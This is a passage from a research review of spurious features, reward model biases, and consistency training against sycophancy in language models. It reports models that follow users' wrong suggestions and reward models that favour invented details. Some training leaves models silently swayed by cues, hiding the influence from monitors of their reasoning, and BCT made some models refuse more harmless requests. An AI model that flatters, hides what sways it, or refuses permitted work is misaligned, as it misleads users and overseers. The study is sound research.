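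These gaps probably overstate the typical effect, because Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap for each object. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be harder to see for other reasons. The open models in the study had 7 to 11 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Still, SpurLens handled 100 ImageNet classes without human supervision, whereas an earlier method that relied on people found no spurious cue for nearly two thirds of all ImageNet classes. Finding candidate nuisances therefore seems to scale better than removing them.

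Further training can help with nuisances that nobody has listed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained large vision-language models on synthetic examples of spurious cues. The models then did better on kinds of cue that were not in the training data, but their overall performance got worse.

Most research on removing nuisances uses much smaller models. Park and colleagues, for example, used ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) for images and BERT (about 110 million) for text. No one seems to have published a test of invariant risk minimization or environment inference in the pretraining of a model with billions of parameters, or on data with more than a handful of known nuisances.

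### Retraining only the last layer

An ordinarily trained network often learns the useful features but gives them too little weight in its last layer. Retraining that layer takes little compute, and earlier studies found that it could raise worst-group accuracy even when the retraining data were as biased as the original data. If that were generally true, discovering nuisances would be much less necessary.

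Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer works. They varied the balance of the groups in both the original training data and the held-out data used for retraining, from rare groups one twentieth the size of the common ones to groups of equal size. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and did not significantly help when both had the same imbalance.

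Some methods seem to avoid this by balancing the groups indirectly. Automatic Feature Reweighting, for example, has no group labels for its held-out data, but it weights each example in proportion to *e*^(−γ*p*), where *p* is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label. If γ is 4, an example with *p* = 0.05 counts about 43 times as much as one with *p* = 0.99. This is in effect another form of environment inference, based on hard examples.

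Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, offer a remedy that needs neither group labels nor hard examples. A penalty on large weights biases a linear classifier toward features that vary widely, because they need only small weights to affect the predictions. For a given effect on the predictions, the penalty is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the variance of the feature. A nuisance feature on five times the scale of the useful one has 25 times the variance, so it incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the network's features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.

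In one simulation, the useful feature predicts the label almost perfectly and the nuisance feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. When the sample is very large and there are even more noise features than examples, the paper's theorem implies that the whitened classifier gives the useful feature about 46 times the weight of the nuisance feature, after adjusting for their different scales. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

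But in that simulation, the useful feature is also the better predictor. In Coloured MNIST the better predictor is colour, so putting colour and shape on the same scale would not stop a classifier from using colour. Whitening can correct an unwarranted preference for a prominent feature, but it doesn't identify which of two predictive features is the nuisance.

### A conflict with defences against corrupted data

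Many of these methods give extra weight to examples that a model finds hard, on the assumption that they come from rare groups. But deliberately corrupted examples can be just as hard to learn. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a dataset contains both in *Like Oil and Water*.

On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice selected about 95% of the waterbirds on land for extra weight, as intended, but also at least 98% of the corrupted images. In one experiment with the celebrity portraits, giving the corrupted images extra weight raised the attack's success rate from under 1% to almost 98%. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% with or without that extra weight, so it would not have revealed the problem. A method that clusters a network's internal features had the same weakness.

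Defences that delete suspicious examples have the opposite problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested one that removed most of the corrupted images, but also most of the rarest legitimate group. On a sample of the celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% when they stopped the defence from deleting rare groups and 40.5% when they didn't.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, corrupted examples are very likely to have a higher loss than legitimate examples from a rare group. A rule that gives extra weight to every example above some level of loss will therefore almost always include the corrupted examples if it includes the rare group. Combining a defence against corrupted examples with a method for rare groups did not resolve the conflict, because a strict defence deleted too many of the rare examples and a lenient one left enough corrupted examples for the other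 method to amplify.

A small reference set might help if it were uncorrupted and included enough examples from every group, but whoever assembles it would have to know what the groups are.

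## Can the irrelevant features that sway reward models be found automatically?

In most of the experiments so far, the label was a fact, such as a bird's species. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers, instead learns from records of which of two answers someone preferred. Whether length or flattery should affect the score is a question of values that can't be checked against a fact.

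The usual way to train a reward model *r* assumes that, for a prompt *x*, people choose answer *y*₁ over answer *y*₂ with probability

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people mostly chose the longer answer, giving points for length lowers the training loss, just as using colour does in Coloured MNIST.

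A language model then learns to write answers that score well without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, its new probability of writing *y* is proportional to

(original probability of *y*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose the reward model gives bulleted answers half a point too much. Between two otherwise equal answers, that is a mild preference of 62% to 38%. But if β is 0.1, the ratio between the probabilities of the bulleted and the plain answer grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A small error in the reward model can become a strong habit in the language model.

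### Five biases chosen in advance

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness affect reward models. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

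The four reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. The figure was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% for lists. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

All four models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the biases in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models therefore seem to have exaggerated mild patterns in the data. Preference data may not be the only source of bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues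 (2026) studied ten open reward models and traced differences in the values they favour to the language models they were built from.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Further training on these pairs reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by almost five points for lists, because the models had favored lists about as much as people did and now favored them less. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

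Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the five features themselves, from habits that earlier research had mostly documented. Their method would not reveal a sixth.

### Searching without a list

*UNMASK* looked for unlisted biases in a preference benchmark but did not test whether they changed any reward model's scores. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases directly in a leading open reward model. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it to an answer raises the reward on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, prefers the answer without it.

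Their search starts with a language model, which looks at sampled answers and their scores and suggests attributes that might explain high scores. Other models rewrite answers with and without each attribute. The search keeps the attributes that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge, and a language model proposes variations on them for the next round. One series of variations began with "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward. It passed through doubled words and extra spacing, and ended with triple spaces between words. In that round, triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 on average, while the judge preferred answers with them only 3% of the time.

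The search covered 20 topics. After statistical tests and a manual check, 17 candidate features remained, from seven topics. On new prompts, ten of the 17 passed a stricter test for both the reward model and the judge. One candidate, a made-up quotation from an official, suggested a broader bias, so Wang and colleagues tested invented details in general. Adding them to answers about fictitious events raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the altered answers only 15.6% of the time.

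Wang and colleagues also planted known biases in a reward model to see what the first step would miss. That step could suggest the right attribute even when random noise nearly hid the effect, but it worked best when a fair number of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair number didn't. It could not suggest an attribute that appeared in none of them. Some of the biases may do little harm because language models rarely produce the text that triggers them. For example, a model that almost never writes triple spaces will rarely be rewarded for them.

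### RewardExplainer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain a given reward model's preferences and then use the explanations to correct it:

1. GPT-4o explains why the reward model scored one answer above another, and a smaller model, the explainer, learns to imitate these explanations. Each names one specific behaviour, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".
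2. The explainer proposes several behaviours for each new pair of answers.
3. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.
4. The explainer trains further to favour explanations that pass over ones that fail.
5. Language models filter and group the explanations to find behaviours that seem unrelated to quality. GPT-4o adds these to rejected answers, and the reward model trains on the results.

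For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions. The figure was 32.3% for the same explainer before the fourth step, 35.6% for GPT-4o, and 21.1% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. Testing the explanations therefore improved them, but more than half still failed.

From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, adding neighbouring topics, assertive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty. Finding padding is not fully independent evidence, because the explainer's training data included the rewritten answers from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which covers length.

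The table shows how the final step changes scores on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench, which tests general ability. "Ordinary data" means further training on the same number of unedited preference pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardHackBench, original | RewardHackBench, ordinary data | RewardHackBench, targeted data | JudgeBench, original | JudgeBench, targeted data |
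|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

The targeted data helped all three models, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. Targeting the discovered biases added about three points on the first two models and less than half a point on the third.

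### Naming what should matter

A developer may find it easier to list the merits of an answer than the irrelevant features that might sway a reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that starts from the merits. A language model names the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

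Crome uses a second set of pairs to train the reward model to ignore irrelevant features. It makes each pair by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. For example, a long and a short answer about exercise might appear under a question about the French Revolution. Neither answers that question, so Crome labels the pair a tie, with a target probability of 50%. The reward model should then learn not to reward length, formatting or any other difference between the two answers, even one that nobody has listed. Before training, Crome filters out most of the easy new pairs, keeping those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

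Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It was also more robust on reWordBench, which changes the wording of inputs but keeps their meaning.

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the named attributes and that this relation would stay the same with other annotators. If the language model fails to name a merit, the edits will not teach it to the reward model. Joshi and He found the same weakness in edits that covered only part of a sentence's meaning. Even with the ties, a reward model could give every off-topic answer the same low score and still reward length in on-topic answers. The gains suggest that this did not happen much, but the ties alone do not rule it out.

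### Separating hidden factors

Other methods are designed to split a reward model's internal features into intended and spurious factors. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove when this is possible. They treat each prompt and answer as generated by hidden factors, and call the intended factors identifiable if the data determine them up to a reversible change of coordinates.

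Their first theorem requires a measured stand-in for the nuisance, such as the length of the answer. It makes three assumptions:

- The text determines all the hidden factors.
- The intended factors are statistically independent of the stand-in.
- Anything that involves the spurious factors becomes more or less likely when the stand-in changes.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so if length is the stand-in, the method treats thoroughness as spurious and discards it.

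The second theorem requires several annotators and a record of who made which judgement, instead of a stand-in. Each annotator's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the factors plus noise, and both the factors and the weights must vary enough. The data then determine the factors that all the annotators share. If one annotator relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, the shared ones are 3 and 4. The shared factors are the intended ones only if every annotator uses all the intended factors and no spurious factor sways every annotator.

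The annotators here have the same role as environments in invariant risk minimization. If they all enjoy flattery, flattery looks exactly like a merit, which fits the proof that pooled data alone cannot separate stable features from spurious ones. In their practical method and experiments, Ng and colleagues use the version with a stand-in.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which learns from ordinary preference pairs. It encodes each answer in two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A third network reconstructs the original features from both parts, so the encoder cannot simply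 discard information.

Yang and colleagues report reward models that are more accurate and less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But their objective sorts information by whether it predicts preferences, so if length predicts them strongly, training favors putting length in the part of the encoding that determines the reward. The improvement may come from the limit on information, which would remove irrelevant features first if they predict preferences less well than the quality of the response does.

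### Editing the reward model itself

If developers already know the bias, they may be able to suppress it without retraining the reward model. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five style features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Their method, CIRM, fixes these neurons at their median values when the model scores an answer. It changes fewer than 2% of the model's neurons, mostly in the early layers.

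They compared CIRM with a fixed penalty per character and with a method that estimates the effect of length by local regression and subtracts it. The table gives results for FsfairX on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part, and the worse answer has it in the hard part.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
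| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

Local regression roughly reversed the bias, while CIRM left it almost unchanged. With a different reward model, CIRM raised accuracy on the hard part from 45.7% to 47.6%. CIRM had a clearer effect on language models. When Shinoda and colleagues used reward models with CIRM to choose training data for Llama 3, its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose by one to three points, whereas the length penalty lowered it.

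Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a direction from the model's internal features instead of fixing individual neurons. They average the features of answers with the bias, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to a vector *p* of length 1. They then replace each answer's feature vector *h* with

*h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*,

which removes the whole component along *p* when α is 1.

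Tests of five reward models show that biases can survive earlier corrections or reverse. For school mathematics problems, the tests compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of about 170 words and with a correct one padded to about 480. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, were more likely to choose the incorrect solution when the correct one was long. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

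The same technique reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, biases towards answers in certain positions. It failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues picked questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The reward models also slightly preferred the writing style of particular language models, which Fein and colleagues consider too entangled with content for this kind of simple correction.

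### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can make a language model rely more on another, much as training a bird classifier to ignore the background made it rely more on a watermark. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted up to eight points from the reward per 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments).

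| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Caveats make an answer longer, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident, so a model under pressure to be brief is likely to drop its caveats.

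Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can certify the correction, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and varies only the language model trained against the reward model. In one case the correction works. In the other three it works but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another, or removes something useful. The test scores are identical in all four cases because they do not depend on what the language model later writes.

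A better check is to train a language model against the corrected reward model, or have the reward model pick the best of many answers, and then measure the quality of the results and their other features. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all this evidence. Even this check covers only the features someone decided to measure.

### When length and confidence are merits

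As with *UNMASK*, showing that a feature changes the reward doesn't show whether it should, and in automatic searches another language model makes much of that judgement. *RewardExplainer* gives an example that shows why this is difficult. A user says that a system's accuracy should be around 70%, varying by about two points between runs, and asks what to expect. The supposedly biased answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question, and a reward model shouldn't reward that. But an answer of "68% to 72%" would also state its uncertainty precisely, and it would be better than "around 70%".

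Fein and colleagues treat the opposite tendency as the bias. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and all five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. They want the reward model to favour confidence when the answer is right and doubt when it is wrong, which would be impossible if the model ignored confidence completely. When they completely removed the directions for stated confidence, the correlation between the confidence a reward model favoured and the correctness of its answers rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

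Automatic searches can also flag good advice. One of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidate features was suggesting a mental health professional to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory. For each new dataset, *BiasReducer* (2026) ranks attributes such as length and confidence by their influence on the reward model's scores, then edits the model's last layer to reduce that influence. But an attribute may have a large influence because it matters for the questions in that dataset.

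Judging whether a feature is relevant is easier when there is a correct answer. In the mathematics test, Fein and colleagues required only that padding a correct solution should not make the reward model score it below an incorrect one. The model did not have to ignore length altogether. Most requests for advice or essays have no correct answer to check against, and the usual standard for them is what people prefer.

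That standard is open to dispute when the feature is flattery. Even before the correction, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. Training them against sycophancy raised their disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers describe this as overcorrection, but someone who thinks people like flattery too much might call it an improvement.

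## Can a language model be trained to ignore how a request is framed?

Suppose someone asks a language model "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5" in three ways. The first is the question alone. The second adds "I believe the answer is B". In the third, the conversation already contains the answer B, written in the model's name, and the user asks the model to explain its reasoning. The model should give the same answer each time because the sum is the same.

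*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) defines a cue as text added to a request that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. Language models often follow cues to wrong answers. When the cue is the user's opinion, this is called sycophancy, and reward models can encourage it.

### Sycophancy as a failure of invariance

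Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formula that scores a pair of prompts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, together with the model's answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂:

φ = 1[R(*x*₁, *x*₂) → S(*y*₁, *y*₂)] − 1

R is true if the prompts mean the same but reveal different user preferences. S is true if the answers mean the same. The bracket equals 1 when "if R, then S" holds and 0 when it does not. The score is therefore −1 if the answer changes along with the user's preference, and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the average score toward 0.

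For example, suppose a model answers B to the plain question 5% of the time and to the cued question 40% of the time. Two answers drawn at random, one to each question, agree with probability 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59, so the average score is −0.41. If the cue had no effect, the answers would still sometimes disagree, and the average would be about −0.10. The formula therefore penalizes ordinary randomness as well as sycophancy.

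A model that answers A to every question gets a perfect consistency score, so Pres and colleagues combine that score with an ordinary training objective that rewards good answers to individual prompts.

### Matching the response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, train the model to respond to the cued prompt as it does to the plain one. For the sum above, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works as follows:

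1. Ask the model the plain question and save its response, such as "2 + 2 is 4, so the answer is (A)."
2. Put a cue in front of the question, such as "A math expert usually answers (B)."
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the cued prompt.

The training loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*_cued), where *y* is the saved response and *p* is the probability that the model gives it in reply to the cued prompt. For example, if the saved response is the single letter A and the cue lowers its probability to 40%, the loss is 0.92. If training brings the probability back to 95%, the loss falls to 0.05.

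Chua and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. They point each cue at a randomly chosen option, so it is sometimes right, because they want the model to learn that cues carry no information, not that cues are always wrong.

### Matching the model's internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of the prompt. In the example, the tokens from "What is 2 + 2?" onwards appear in both prompts, but their activations differ because they also depend on the tokens before them, which in one prompt include the remark about the expert.

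ACT records the activations *h*₀ that the original model produces for the plain prompt. It then trains the model to reproduce them when the cue is there, by minimizing

the average over layers and shared tokens of ‖*h*(*x*_cued) − *h*₀(*x*_plain)‖².

The loss excludes the cue's tokens because they have no counterpart in the plain prompt. It also excludes the response, so ACT never trains the model on a target answer.

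Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training. They copied the activations for the plain prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the cued prompt. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Copying activations at a single layer raised it to only 65%. ACT later reached 64% on this model, so training achieved less than half of the 37-point gain from the first test.

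Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match attention patterns instead. A model has many attention heads, and each one assigns every token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine where the token takes its information from. Attention consistency training minimizes

the average over layers, heads and shared tokens of JSD(*A*_plain, *A*_cued),

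where *A* stands for a set of weights and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is 0 for identical weights and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, for weights that don't overlap at all. If a head splits its attention 80–20 between the two answer options in the plain prompt and 50–50 in the cued one, the divergence is about 0.05.

Both methods depend on where the cue is. Each token can only be influenced by earlier tokens, so a cue that comes after the answer options doesn't change how the model processes the question. The cue can then affect only the few tokens that the two prompts share at the end, which leaves little to train on.

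### Matching how often the model gives the cued answer

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) object in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that the earlier methods constrain too much. The saved response in BCT comes from a prompt without a cue, so it never mentions one. Training on such responses can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. Anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning would then miss the influence.

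Their method, rate-matching consistency training, uses reinforcement learning and constrains only the final answer. It samples many responses to each version of the prompt and counts how often the model gives the cued answer. Let *p* be this rate with the cue and *p*_ref the rate without it. Each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

−(*p* − *p*_ref) · (*T* − *p*),

where *T* is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't.

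If the model answers B 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, answering B with the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and answering A earns +0.14. Training makes B less likely until the two rates are equal, when every reward is zero. If the rate with the cue dropped to 2%, answering B would earn a small positive reward. The method therefore doesn't train the model to avoid whatever the user suggests, and unlike the formula of Pres and colleagues, it doesn't penalize chance disagreements.

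The reference can also be the average rate over several framings, so the method works even when no plain version of the prompt exists.

### Results for the trained cue and for others

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 questions in which the user suggests an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it on different question sets and with eight other types of cue. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For "Are you sure?", they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They trained a control model on its own responses to prompts without cues.

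| Effect of the cue (percentage points) | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square next to a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| False earlier answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of the eight untrained types | 43 | 38 | 27 |

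BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the other types by 37% on average. The control accounts for about a third of that 37%. Transfer is also hard to predict. Chua and colleagues consider the false earlier answer one of the cues most similar to a suggested answer, yet its effect fell by only a quarter. Training on many paraphrases of the suggestion helped, since the average reduction for other cues was only 20% when they used a single wording.

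Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on newer models, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The second is its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion. The last column shows results for ordinary training on responses that GPT-3.5 gave to plain prompts.

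| | Before training | BCT | ACT | GPT-3.5's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

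Both methods raised the Gemma models' resistance to wrong suggestions by 10 to 15 points, mostly without lowering their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by far the most capable model, already resisted 86% of wrong suggestions. BCT added about three points. The gain from ACT was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Both methods also increased resistance to prompts designed to manipulate a model into giving harmful answers. BCT increased it more than ACT did, but also made some models refuse more harmless requests.

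Gautam and colleagues got much larger reductions from the methods that match internal states. They trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 prompts each. On held-out cued prompts, attention consistency training left on average 2% of the cue's original effect, ACT left 4% and BCT left 78%. The BCT result is probably due more to the training settings than to the method. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, BCT did not reduce the effect of a suggested answer on MMLU questions, whereas Irpan and colleagues found a 12-point improvement on a model of the same name.

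These gains barely carried over to a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, where a model that ignored the user's views would score 50%. The five models averaged 90% before training and 84% after attention consistency training. The only large improvement came from BCT on Gemma 3 27B, whose score fell from 92% to 46%. A model can learn to ignore "I think the answer is B" almost completely and still tailor its answers to the user in other ways.

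Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and on GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The training cue was someone else's argument for a wrong option, and BCT reduced its effect more than rate matching did. On five other types of cue, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching lowered the average effect on GPT OSS. BCT made GPT OSS significantly more likely to go along with a false earlier answer.

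When a cue had changed the answer, both models mentioned it much less often after BCT than before. After rate matching, they mentioned cues about as often as before or more often, except that GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less. So the worry about hidden influence is justified for BCT, and rate matching mostly avoids the problem.

The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set on which the two models were right only 13% and 11% of the time without a cue. The results therefore mainly concern questions that the models couldn't answer anyway. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching sampled 256 responses to each question, or more than 16,000 in total, so it saves data but uses more computation.

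The papers use different models, cues and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the four methods. Gupta and colleagues have since used all four to train models on the same data.

### Targets that do not go stale

Developers often reuse example responses written by people or older models to train new ones. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways these examples become outdated. They teach an old policy if the developer has since changed the guidelines for how the model should respond, and they may teach the new model to answer less well if a weaker model wrote them. Consistency training avoids both problems because the model being trained generates its own target responses. The developer has to generate new targets for each new model, because saved ones would also become outdated.

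The evidence that fresh responses work better than old ones is strongest when the old ones come from a much older model. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's responses lowered its accuracy from 90% to 66% and made it more sycophantic. The same responses did not lower the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B. In the experiments on manipulative prompts, the old responses came from models only one generation back and worked sometimes better and sometimes worse than fresh ones.

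BCT trains on the model's own answers, so if the model gets the plain question wrong, it learns to give the same wrong answer when a cue is present. Consistency training can even amplify sycophancy, according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026).

### Who chooses the cues?

All four methods enforce invariances that a person has listed. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to supply the plain prompts, the ways of adding cues to them, and filters that remove prompts the model handles badly even without cues. Rate matching can work without a plain prompt, but someone has to choose the framings to compare and define the behaviour to count. People also write the tests. *SyPS* (2026), for example, measures sycophancy with eight hand-designed versions of each prompt, from a neutral one to one that tells the model to judge independently.

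The training doesn't discover which cues are irrelevant. A developer has to list them, as with recolouring the digits in Coloured MNIST. The list matters somewhat less because the training also transfers to some cues that aren't on it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) suggests that this may happen because different cues act through the same small set of components in the model. But transfer was weak for false earlier answers and for arguments, and a developer can't measure it for a cue that nobody has thought of.

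### Searching for influential framings

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automatically search for attributes of a prompt that change a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. A language model reads 30 example inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might affect the decisions. Other models then write two versions of many applications, one with more of the attribute and one with less.

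If the attribute has no effect, the decision should flip in one direction about as often as in the other. The search keeps an attribute if the imbalance is statistically significant after correcting for the number of attributes tested. It drops the attribute if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. The search rediscovered effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found some that were not on their lists:

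- A formal tone raised the loan approval rate by 3.3 percentage points in Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 in Gemma 3 27B.
- Signs of proficiency in English raised it by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models.
- Knowledge of Spanish raised the rate at which QwQ-32B selected candidates for interviews by 4.0 points, although the job description did not mention languages.

The effects are small, but a gap of 4.4 points means 44 more approvals per thousand applications when the same finances are described in more formal language. The search is fairly reliable for attributes that it tests. When the researchers told a model to secretly favour or disfavour something, the search detected 34 of 40 of these biases. It cannot find an attribute that the first language model never proposes, and a quality check discarded 42% of the proposals, mainly because the rewritten versions differed in other ways too.

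A second approach starts from odd behaviour instead of a list of attributes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly taken from real conversations. Another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges whether these experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

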